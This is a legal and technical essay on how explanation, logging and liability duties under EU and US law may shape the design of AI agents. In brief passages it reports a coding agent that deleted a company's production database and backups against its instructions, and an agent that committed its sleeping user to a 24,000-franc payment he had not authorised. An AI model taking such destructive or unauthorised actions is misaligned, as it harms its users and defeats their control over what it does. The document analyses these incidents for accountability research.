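# How explanation requirements in legal liability shape the design of AI agents

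## AI agents, explanations and the laws that demand them

Data protection law, the European Union's AI Act, administrative law, product liability and negligence law can all require people to account for what an automated system did. These explanation duties include giving a person reasons, keeping company records, and handing evidence to the other side in a lawsuit. Companies now build AI agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of returning a single answer. It is still an open question whether explanation duties change how developers build these agents or only the paperwork around them.

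### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools such as search, email or payments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features of how an agent works: it breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside software, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself (for example, by sending an email or moving money), and adjusts its plan based on the results.

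The AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's existing definitions are wide enough to cover agents, though it calls the Commission's thinking on them preliminary. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for several agents working together. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) rejects a similar distinction drawn by the EU's data protection supervisor, because a single model with tools already has the feature the paper considers essential, a loop in which the agent reasons, acts, observes the result and repeats. A language model on its own produces its output in one pass. By this standard, even a very powerful model is not an agent if it only produces text, while a small, old model is one if it runs in a loop and can write to a database.

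Recruitment is one of the common uses that Nannini and colleagues describe. An invented example of such a task might run like this:

1. An employer types an instruction: shortlist five of the 80 applicants for a warehouse supervisor's job, invite them to interview, and send the rest a polite refusal.
2. The model at the centre of the agent writes a plan: read the advertisement, fetch the applications, compare them with the requirements, rank them, book times, send the emails.
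3. The agent makes its first tool calls, which are requests to other software. The applicant database returns 80 files and a text-extraction program turns them into plain text. One CV is a scanned image, and for that one the program returns an empty page.
4. The model compares each text with the advertisement, which requires a forklift licence. Beside the empty page it writes "no licence found", and it ranks that applicant near the bottom.
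5. Calls to the calendar and email programs book five interviews and send 75 refusals. The agent reports that the task is complete.

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system. The trace is the part of the log that covers this one task, from the instruction to the last email, including every tool call and any human approval. The model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, such as the plan in step 2.

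A single prediction, such as a credit score, can be explained by estimating how much each part of the input *x* contributed to the output *y = f(x)*. An agent's run, however, is a sequence of steps, which *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) writes as τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T). Each step has a state *s* (the information the agent has at that moment), an action *a* and an observation *o* that comes back. The empty page in step 3 did harm only because of what happened in step 4, and the email in step 5 looks faultless on its own.

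Chaduvula and colleagues tested how well existing methods handle this. SHAP and LIME, two standard tools that score the influence of each input, gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On agent runs from two benchmarks, the same tools identified kinds of behaviour associated with success overall but could not reliably locate what went wrong in a particular run. Checking each trace against a list of possible faults worked better. One fault, losing track of the current state of the task, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs and was associated with a 49% reduction in the probability of success. These figures show association only, and they depend on labels from a single language model, which checked the traces without seeing whether the runs had succeeded.

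Explanations can also be too long to review. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, observe that ChatGPT's agent mode displays more steps as it works than users can review, and they suggest that this burden may make people less inclined to oversee the agent.

### Four meanings of "explanation"

Suppose the applicant with the scanned CV, who has held a forklift licence for ten years, writes to ask why she got no interview. The employer could answer in at least four ways, and one answer can't substitute for another.

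One answer is that the extraction program returned an empty page and the model ranked her on that. This is a faithful explanation, meaning one that names the factors that in fact produced the output. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a study by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, argues that American law seeks roughly this when it requires an explanation from a person. The explanation should identify the main factors, show whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or account for different outcomes in two similar cases. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change ("with a readable CV you would have ranked fourth"). Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that an investigator can test such a statement without seeing inside the system, by changing that one input,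 running the system again and comparing the results. The test is less reliable with an agent, because a second run may take different steps and the databases it consults may have changed.

A justification, by contrast, gives the grounds on which a decision was right. In the hiring example, the grounds would be that the job requires a licence, the law allows an employer to insist on one, and the applicant has none. That justification would read well but be wrong. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, which must also show why the decision was just. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that in consumer credit only a legal justification protects the borrower, and that a list of factors and weights often complies with the law in form only. The demand for justification is most explicit for public bodies,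 which must state the factual and legal grounds of a decision. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that machine-learning algorithms are not designed to handle such grounds directly.

The employer might instead send the applicant the record of events. A raw trace is hard to read, so Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a system that turns one into a readable account. It splits the goal into separate requirements and answers three yes-or-no questions about each one at every step: whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, whether anything the agent wrote supports that, and whether anything returned from outside the agent supports it. Of the eight possible combinations of answers, four count as mismatches between conduct and evidence. In tests on two benchmarks,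 human and AI judges found the resulting accounts more faithful and more complete than those from a model simply prompted to explain the trace.

However, an explanation counts as "faithful" here if it matches the trace, even if it doesn't name the real cause. The method also treats a step as consistent when only the agent's own notes support it, so the note "no licence found" might be enough for the empty page to pass the check.

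Last, an explanation can describe the system's general logic, which is to rank applicants by how well their CVs match the advertised requirements. This is true but doesn't help her. Computer scientists call it a global explanation, as opposed to a local one about a single case.

An employer that has kept only a complete trace can supply the record, but not the other explanations. The trace includes the empty page, but it does not establish that the empty page caused the low ranking, because the model might have ranked the applicant low for some other reason. The trace also does not contain an argument that the licence is a fair requirement, and one run reveals little about how the system treats applicants in general.

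In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a small software company called PocketOS with a single call to its cloud provider, according to the company's founder. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Live Science reported the founder's account in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a title taken from the confession the agent wrote afterwards. The quoted line describes the deletion as a violation of the agent's instructions. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the event by the model itself or by a separate method, and however fluent it is, it does not establish what led to the call.

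### Three families of explanation duty

European law has no general rule that every AI decision must be explainable, as *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) pointed out while the AI Act was still a draft. Instead, laws in Europe and elsewhere impose separate duties to explain, which are best grouped by who receives the explanation.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When | On failure |
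|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The organisation that took the decision | The person affected | After the decision, often on request | A complaint, a fine, or a court that sets the decision aside |
| Records | The company that built or runs the system | A regulator | Throughout the system's use, whether or not anything goes wrong | Fines, or an order to correct or withdraw the system |
| Evidence | A party to a lawsuit, usually the defendant | The opponent, under the court's control | Once the claim has some support | The court may presume or infer the disputed fact against that party |

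The AI Act contains a recent duty to give reasons. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those in listed uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and safety parts of regulated products. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person who faces a significant adverse decision based on the output of most listed high-risk systems can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. Górski notes that for consumer loans, that other law is the Consumer Credit Directive. Data protection law has an older and vaguer right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Explainability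 and the Law*, Mesinovic describes the extent of that right as unclear.

The duty to keep records, by contrast, exists before anyone has a grievance. The AI Act's logging rule, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. For uses such as hiring, it applies from December 2027. Companies that breach their duties as providers can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*.

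Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs outside contract, imposes no general duty to give reasons. It relies instead on burdens of proof and the disclosure of evidence. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe the usual American sequence: the injured party first produces some evidence of a wrongful decision, and the defendant must then offer an innocent explanation or concede the error. In some fields the threshold is low, and statistics showing that an employer's process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to shift the burden. If a party fails to keep information it should have kept, a court may draw inferences against it or penalise it for poor record-keeping.

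Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for an injury it caused, whatever its reasons for acting. Disclosure can still matter in such cases. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer that fails to disclose relevant evidence faces a rebuttable presumption that its product was defective, so the court takes the defect as proved unless the manufacturer disproves it.

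### How a duty could reach the design

A company must respond to a legal duty, and there are at least five things it could change.

A company that must explain its decisions could choose an interpretable model, one whose calculation a person can follow directly, such as a points table. Górski reports that financial institutions often prefer simple models that their staff can work with. Builders of agents have much less choice. Mesinovic observes that simple rule-based systems cannot handle tasks such as summarising contracts, and according to Nannini and colleagues, the vast majority of agents are built from a large language model that calls tools.

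Developers have more scope to change the structure around the model. Osmond and Jego argue that an agent's autonomy lies in its standing instructions, its permissions and the code that runs the loop, all of which a developer can alter without touching the model. In the hiring example, the language model could collect facts from the CVs while a points table ranks the candidates, and a fixed rule could stop the run whenever a file comes back empty. But a company could also follow the advice of Doshi-Velez and colleagues to treat the explanation system as separate from the AI system. Their explanation system is a simple rule that must give the same answer as the original system for cases close to the one in dispute. Adding one may satisfy the company's duty to explain without changing the agent.

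Designers have to decide in advance what to log, because software keeps only what they arranged to store. Doshi-Velez and colleagues contrast this with a doctor, who can still give reasons when sued even without having written anything down. Designers often have good reasons, such as privacy, to store little. If they expect a dispute, they can keep the inputs and intermediate steps so that someone can rerun the case, or build a tamper-evident log, in which later changes and deletions can be detected.

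A company can also give a person a larger role by adding a confirmation gate, a point at which the agent must stop and get a person's approval before acting. Someone who has studied the shortlist can give reasons for it. But companies may also like the gate because it might take the decision outside the EU's restriction on automated decisions, which, according to Mesinovic, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Whether the person's signature is a real check depends on what they see and how long they have to review it.

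Finally, the company can decide not to deploy the agent, or not to use it for that purpose. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it is used in, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects, not on its internal architecture. An employer that stops using an agent to rank applicants and uses it only to book interviews may avoid most of the burden. They also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. No court has ruled on this legal opinion, but if it is right, companies can for now lawfully use such agents only for purposes that are not high-risk.

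### What would count as evidence of an effect

People disagree about which of these changes companies will make. Some expect liability and reason-giving rules to favour explainable agents, leading developers to choose models and structures that are easier to explain. Others expect the law to change what agents record but not how they reach decisions. Sceptics expect paperwork and avoidance, including approvals that nobody takes seriously.

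An agent's excellent logs do not show that the law shaped its design, because developers want traces anyway. Vineis and colleagues found that existing work on traces mostly serves debugging, monitoring and failure analysis. Evidence of the law's influence would include a documented motive, such as an engineering document that names the rule. The design change would also have to come after the rule and be missing or weaker in places without it.

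All of this evidence can mislead. Companies may cite compliance for features they wanted for other reasons, and agents are changing so quickly that a design change will follow almost any date, whether or not a law took effect then. The comparison between places can instead hide a real effect of the law, because a company that sells one product worldwide will keep the logs required in Europe even in countries that don't require them.

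Górski cites survey evidence that partly supports a link between legal explanation requirements and the design of AI systems. Financial institutions cite law among their main reasons for adopting internal rules on explainable AI. In legal practice, where such pressure is weaker, at least one survey found that effectiveness took priority over explanation. The comparison is rough because banks and law firms differ in many other ways, and adopting an internal rule does not show that an institution changed how its systems are designed.

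A proper before-and-after comparison is not yet possible for the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Any changes developers have made so far are at most responses to duties they expect. Older duties, such as the American requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit, have a much longer record.

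## The view that liability will favour explainable agents

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to one view, it will lead developers to build agents whose conduct a person can follow. A professional who relies on a system that nobody can check may look careless in court, so professionals will prefer systems they can check, and developers will build what professionals buy. Each step is a prediction, and so far these predictions come mainly from scholars and hardly at all from court judgments.

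### Models that a doctor or manager can question

Hacker, Krestel and colleagues (2020) made the argument in *Explainable AI under contract and tort law* about machine-learning models that give a single prediction. They considered data protection law a weak source of explanation duties, since a company might avoid them by involving a person in the decision. Liability law still applies when a person is involved. Under the German and American law they examined, a doctor must meet the medical standard of care whether or not a computer contributed to the diagnosis.

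In medicine, they distinguish permission to use a model from a duty to use it. A doctor may rely on a model only if it clearly outperforms doctors working alone, both in several independent studies and in real clinics. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is too crude a measure of this. Sensitivity and specificity are the shares of ill and healthy patients, respectively, that the model correctly identifies. A missed tumour can grow untreated, so sensitivity may matter more than accuracy in cancer diagnosis.

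Hacker and colleagues conclude that the doctor must choose an explainable model over a black box, meaning one whose workings a person cannot follow, if both perform equally well. If the black box is more accurate, it is the careful choice as long as general medical knowledge is enough for the doctor to notice wrong predictions. But if the doctor needs to see the model's reasons to catch its mistakes, the standard of care requires the explainable model. They expect this to be common, because a doctor who sees only a surprising output can't tell whether the model has made a mistake or found something that doctors miss.

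A duty to use a model is harder to establish. Hospitals don't have to buy every new machine, but the minimum acceptable accuracy rises as better tools become available. Hacker and colleagues set three conditions: the model consistently outperforms professionals, it fits into clinical work, and the hospital or practice can afford it. A small practice that can't afford it would have to refer its patients elsewhere. A model fits into clinical work only if doctors can question its output, so as a rule nobody has a duty to use a black box, even where using one is lawful. Hacker and colleagues allow an exception when a black box has extremely high sensitivity, for example above 0.95, and the hospital has a procedure for disagreements, such as review by a panel of specialists.

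Doctors must still use their own judgement. They aren't negligent if they override the model for sound professional reasons, even if the model turns out to have been right. If they follow a wrong prediction, they are negligent only if the reasons to depart from it were obvious to a professional. Hacker and colleagues conclude from this that blindly following the model is not the safest legal strategy. But a black box gives doctors fewer warning signs, so fewer of its mistakes will be obvious. A doctor who follows one could be safer from liability than a doctor who had an explanation and missed the flaw in it. The argument that liability will favour explainable agents therefore works only if courts also consider whether the model was chosen with reasonable care.

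Company managers who use a model to value a takeover target face a different test, the business judgment rule. It protects them from liability for decisions that turn out badly, as long as they stayed within the law and informed themselves properly. Courts leave the substance of the decision to the managers but look closely at how they gathered their information. A manager who acts on a recommendation without being able to assess it may lose the rule's protection. Hacker and colleagues argue that wrongly recommending a merger is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because a failed merger is expensive to unwind. In some studies, the failure rate after five years is as high as 50%. An explanation would help managers spot a bad recommendation and would also help the other company bodies that share in the decision.

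In *Explainable AI in M&A*, a shorter account of the same argument, Hacker writes that a duty to use such models in mergers is still a long way off. Managers who use one voluntarily should document why they chose it, so that they can later defend the choice as well as the merger.

### What an explanation costs in accuracy

The careful choice would be simple if explainable models were always as accurate as opaque ones. Hacker and colleagues compared the two kinds on spam filtering. They trained seven types of model on about two-thirds of a set of 5,574 text messages and tested them on the other 1,839, of which 247 were spam. The error counts below are calculated from the accuracies they reported.

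| Model | How easily a person can follow the whole model | Accuracy | Approximate errors in 1,839 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Low | 98.5% | 28 |
| Support vector machine | Medium | 98.3% | 31 |
| Logistic regression | Medium | 97.8% | 40 |
| Naive Bayes | High | 97.7% | 42 |
| Random forest | Low | 97.6% | 44 |
| Decision tree | High | 96.5% | 64 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Medium | 94.8% | 96 |

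Naive Bayes weighs the evidence from each word separately, so a person can explain its output by pointing to particular words. For example, "FREE" in capitals appeared 134 times in spam and once in genuine messages. Naive Bayes did as well as the random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow. But the most accurate model was also the most opaque, and it made less than half as many errors as the decision tree.

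The scores make all seven models look better than they are, because a filter that let every message through would score 86.6%. More importantly, the medical argument depends on explanations helping people catch errors, which the study did not test. Hacker and colleagues chose an easy task on purpose. They acknowledge that the best models for harder tasks, such as recognising objects in images, tend to be opaque, and that people need explanations most in those cases.

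The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is more confident. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for data with meaningful columns such as age or number of previous arrests. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A machine-learning model with three rules did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

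Rudin also objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the person receiving an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin therefore proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal as a burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, who must show that no such interpretable model exists. If Hacker and colleagues are right about negligence, doctors already face a similar rule.

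### Rules, permissions and plans outside the model

Rudin's advice does not transfer directly to agents, because no points table can do what their language models do. The proposed ban would not cover those models, since it applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues explain in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) why SHAP, the tool that scores inputs, also fits agents badly. SHAP works out what each of *n* parts contributes by comparing results across all 2ⁿ combinations of parts. This makes sense for the columns of a loan application. But removing the component that takes in information leaves an agent's planning component with nothing to work on, so most combinations are meaningless.

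But developers can make the structure around the model easy to follow. The simplest way is to add a fixed rule that checks each tool call before it runs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four such rules for a customer-service agent at a simulated airline. Each rule takes the name of the tool, the details of the request and the current state of the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One rule blocks cancellations that the airline's policy forbids.

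Without the rules, an agent running on the small model GPT-4o mini succeeded in 29.6% of attempts. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. With the rules, success rose to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repeat of the experiment. Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation rule, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another rule was right only 5% of the time. The more capable GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

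When such a rule blocks a call, the stated reason is a faithful explanation of the block, because the rule stopped the call. It doesn't explain why the model proposed the call. The rules also have to be correct. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that rules extracted from a written policy by a language model are not safe to enforce without further checks, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule can be consistent and still be wrong.

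Permissions work in a similar way. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several research systems that control what each tool call may do, and adds one whose rules can also depend on where information came from. Such a rule could forbid the agent from sending an email whose contents derive from a confidential file.

A third approach separates planning from action. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a design in which a language model writes the whole plan and a reviewer can check it before a separate component carries it out. The plan is a poor guide to the agent's conduct, however, unless the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave agents a plan and left them free to act one step at a time. The agents carried out the planned steps in order in only 12% to 68% of runs, depending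 on the model and the task. Software that enforced the plan raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on simulated physical tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. *NormCode* (2025) also marks which steps of a plan a language model performs and which follow fixed instructions, so that an auditor knows which steps are unpredictable.

### A standard of care for agents

Hacker and colleagues describe duties that fall on doctors and managers, so these duties would affect developers only through what professionals choose to buy. Yao (2026) would place liability on the developers of agents more directly in *Acting with AI*. Yao argues that courts should read the log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. They should not try to look inside the neural network, Yao argues, because interpretability research is too immature to support a verdict.

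Yao distinguishes three types of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a calculator, and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. In collaborative planning, either the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the AI system gives advice and a person acts on it. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it or approved. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons the job for private purposes. The law calls this a "frolic", and the employer is not liable for it. Similarly, the user would not be liable for the agent's drift, and the developer would be liable for a defective design.

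One incident can involve more than one type, so Yao would have courts classify the particular step that did the harm. They would put four questions to the log:

1. Does the trace contain a goal that a person set?
2. Does a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, by doing something irreversible, legally significant, harmful or otherwise consequential for third parties, or outside the user's ordinary environment?

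If nothing connects the goal to the harmful step, the case is drift. If something connects them but the user never authorised the means, it is still collaborative planning. The answer to the fourth question determines whether the agent should have stopped for approval.

Yao applies the questions to an incident that the New York Times reported in an article The Star republished as *AI agents* (2026). One evening in January, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco startup, asked an agent called Tasklet to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent messaged people connected with the event and negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed, against his instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually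 paid nearly 4,000 euros just to attend.

Yao treats the case as collaborative planning because Heyneman had set a goal and the sponsorship was a way to achieve it, even though Heyneman had not authorised the payment. Whether the agent was allowed to take this step would depend on the settings in the log. The answer to the fourth question is clearer, because the agent made a five-figure commitment to a third party while its user was asleep.

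Yao then compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies the result but not the method is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Heyneman chose the goal, while the agent chose the contacts and the terms. The developer or the company deploying the agent may therefore be liable if the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap, limits on its authority or a required confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority to make payments, he would share the blame.

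A court can make a human contractor pay for the harm, but it can't make an agent pay. Yao therefore puts the developer in the contractor's place, as the party that supplied dangerous tools without limits. A court would have to accept this substitution for the comparison to hold.

Andrew Lee, the chief executive of Tasklet's maker, Shortwave, favours the missing precaution. He told the New York Times that users might let an agent draft any number of emails but require it to check with them before sending one. He also told CBS News that agents are "fundamentally hard to trust". Such remarks would make it harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen the need for an approval step, though Lee did not present the precaution as a response to liability.

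Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent Standard" would require four things of developers:

- Confirmation gates: the agent must have one before any high-risk act, and must describe there what it plans to do.
- Shown uncertainty: when someone may rely on its advice, the system must display its sources and how confident it is. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Under Yao's approach, the developer might be liable if the interface had presented those cases as retrieved, but the lawyers would bear most of the blame if it had told them to check.
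- Checks during the run: the agent must periodically confirm that it is still pursuing the user's goal, for instance by renewing its permissions or stopping after a set number of tool calls.
- Forensic logs: the company that controls the logging must keep tamper-evident records of instructions, tool calls, approvals and permissions, or risk a court drawing inferences against it.

Users could still choose an autonomous mode. An informed and specific choice would shift more of the blame to them, but it would not excuse a developer whose agent invented and published defamatory claims.

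Only the displays of uncertainty and the logs explain anything directly. The gates and checks mainly prevent harm, although a gate also records what the user knew and approved. So the standard would favour agents that people can supervise and whose actions they can reconstruct, but the agents' language models could remain as opaque as before.

A court could check for these features in the code and the interface without judging the model's outputs. *Operational Agency* (2026) likewise treats safeguards and human oversight as concrete evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. Yao also points to AB 316, a 2025 California law that prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence, so a developer sued there needs other grounds for its defence.

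### Would courts require it?

Courts often judge care partly by what others in the trade do. If few developers put gates before financial commitments, a developer who leaves them out may seem to have taken ordinary care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that industry standards, such as a future one from the US standards agency NIST, could become accepted practice and help developers defend themselves. A weak standard might then protect developers whose agents are hard to follow.

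Hacker and colleagues, however, argue that custom does not settle the standard of care in medicine, because empirical evidence carries increasing weight and courts can depart even from clinical guidelines. By the same reasoning, tests showing that a cheap rule prevents errors could help a claimant before most developers had adopted it. But results from a simulated airline are much weaker evidence than the clinical validation that Hacker and colleagues would demand of a medical model.

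Another difficulty is that the opaque system may be safer. Suppose 100 patients have a tumour, and a black box misses five of them while an explainable model misses ten. If doctors can't catch any of the black box's mistakes, the explainable model is better for these patients only if its explanations help doctors catch more than five of its ten mistakes without leading them to overrule too many correct predictions. Hacker and colleagues accept that the more accurate model should sometimes be preferred. They expect that explanations will often make the explainable model the better choice, but this depends on how doctors use them in practice.

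Supporters have a better answer for agents, since the external rules and enforced plans that Reddy and Oota tested raised success rates. Confirmation gates have other drawbacks. An agent that had to stop for approval would have made Heyneman wait until morning. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to approving every request, and that checks during the run may encourage people to bypass them.

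No court has adopted the Reasonable Agent Standard. Hacker and colleagues knew of no court that had considered whether doctors must use a machine-learning model to avoid liability, and Yao says the newer framework is untested against judicial outcomes. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the lack of established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents as an open challenge. Yao argues that courts need no new doctrine because they already divide responsibility among clients, contractors, employees and professional advisers. Insurers might act before courts do by charging less for agents with the four safeguards. They have begun to sell AI liability cover, but Yao presents the discount as a proposal, not an existing offer.

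## The view that the law will change what agents record

Yao would have courts judge an agent by its log, without examining its neural network. One alternative to the view that liability will favour explainable agents is that the law will go no further than this in any field. On this view, explanation duties will make developers record more of what their agents do without changing how the agents make decisions. The case for it rests partly on what accountability requires and partly on how legislators wrote the AI Act.

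### Records in place of explanations

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll, in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), argues that people can hold a system's makers to account only if they can establish how the system worked, how it was created and for what purpose. He therefore asks for records of human choices, such as who specified the system and how they tested it, as well as records of what the software did. A company could keep all of these records even for a neural network whose calculations nobody can follow.

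Cobbe, Lee and Singh reach a similar position from administrative law in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). A court can't observe an official's reasoning directly, so it examines what information the official had and what procedure the official followed. They would treat automated decisions the same way. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask which records a reviewer would need from each stage. They argue that an explanation of the model alone covers too little of this process for a regulator to check whether a company obeyed the law. For the applicant with the scanned CV, for example, the trouble began with a text-extraction program and the lack of any check for blank files, and an explanation of the language model might cover neither.

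These arguments concern what accountability should rest on, and neither paper predicts what developers will do. The prediction draws on the wording of the AI Act, which, as Nannini and colleagues put it, "regulates AI systems, not architectural patterns". They consider this deliberate, because a technology-neutral law does not need a new definition whenever designs change. The 2026 amendment added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes that certification bodies use to state which technologies they can assess, but the list sets no requirements for building agents.

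If the law sets the result and the company picks the means, the company will probably pick something inexpensive, such as extra logging, which takes up storage and slows the agent a little. Replacing the language model with a system a person can follow would, for most tasks, mean giving up the agent.

### What the AI Act's design rules leave open

Nannini and colleagues class as high-risk an agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates, so all of the Act's design rules will apply to it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's text of the amended Act, sets out these rules.

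**Article 12** requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The log must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification (roughly, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its purpose);
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale;
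- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

The purposes do not include explaining a decision to a rejected applicant. Her right to an explanation comes from Article 86, which does not specify what the log must contain.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 12 also requires the log to show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Article has no such list for hiring or credit scoring, and it doesn't require a log of every tool call. An agent's provider must therefore decide which events are relevant, though a regulator may later disagree. A tool call that sends a refusal is clearly relevant, but one that looks up free slots in a calendar may not be.

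The Article is less clear about chain of thought, since it mentions neither reasoning nor prompts. A provider could argue that a model's written reasoning is not an "event". A regulator could reply that the passage where an agent changes its plan halfway through is relevant to monitoring.

Article 13 requires providers to design a system so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". For an agent, the output could mean the final shortlist or every intermediate note and email. The instructions for use must describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". They must also tell deployers, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A provider might try to meet the interpretation duty by displaying the model's chain of thought, but this works only if the displayed reasons are the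 real ones.

Article 14 is the hardest provision to reconcile with the view that only records will change. It requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are running. The people in charge must be able to detect anomalies, override the output, and use a stop button or something similar to halt the system "in a safe state". This affects the agent's controls as well as its log. If a recruiter presses stop after the agent has sent 40 of its 75 rejection emails, someone must already have decided what a safe state is and whether emails should wait in a queue before being sent.

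Article 14 still leaves providers a lot of room. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. It does not expressly require a person to confirm a refusal before an AI recruitment agent sends it. None of these controls depends on anyone being able to follow the model's calculation.

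Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If a job applicant complains after eight months, the logs of what the agent did with her CV might therefore be gone, even though the full description of its design is still on file.

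Both Articles apply only to logs under the company's control. An agent's run often passes through a model vendor, an applicant database and an email service, each with its own records. Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

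### When the duties begin

These rules were due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment adopted in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are regulated products or safety parts of them. According to its preamble, the dates were moved because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late.

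A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, if one unit was lawfully sold before the date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A provider that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without an Article 12 log. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

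The exemption may not last long for agents, since developers revise them often. However, neither the amended Article nor the preamble settles whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change of design. If it does, the exemption gives companies an unintended incentive to keep an old model.

### The two logging standards

Engineers will get most of their detailed instructions from technical standards. These are voluntary, but a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists logging among the areas for which the Commission asked for such standards.

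Two draft standards cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how AI systems should log events, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that connects logging to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour, in which the international standard does the technical groundwork and the European one adds the link to the law. Smith, who also co-wrote *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reported in June 2026 that both were unfinished. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment.

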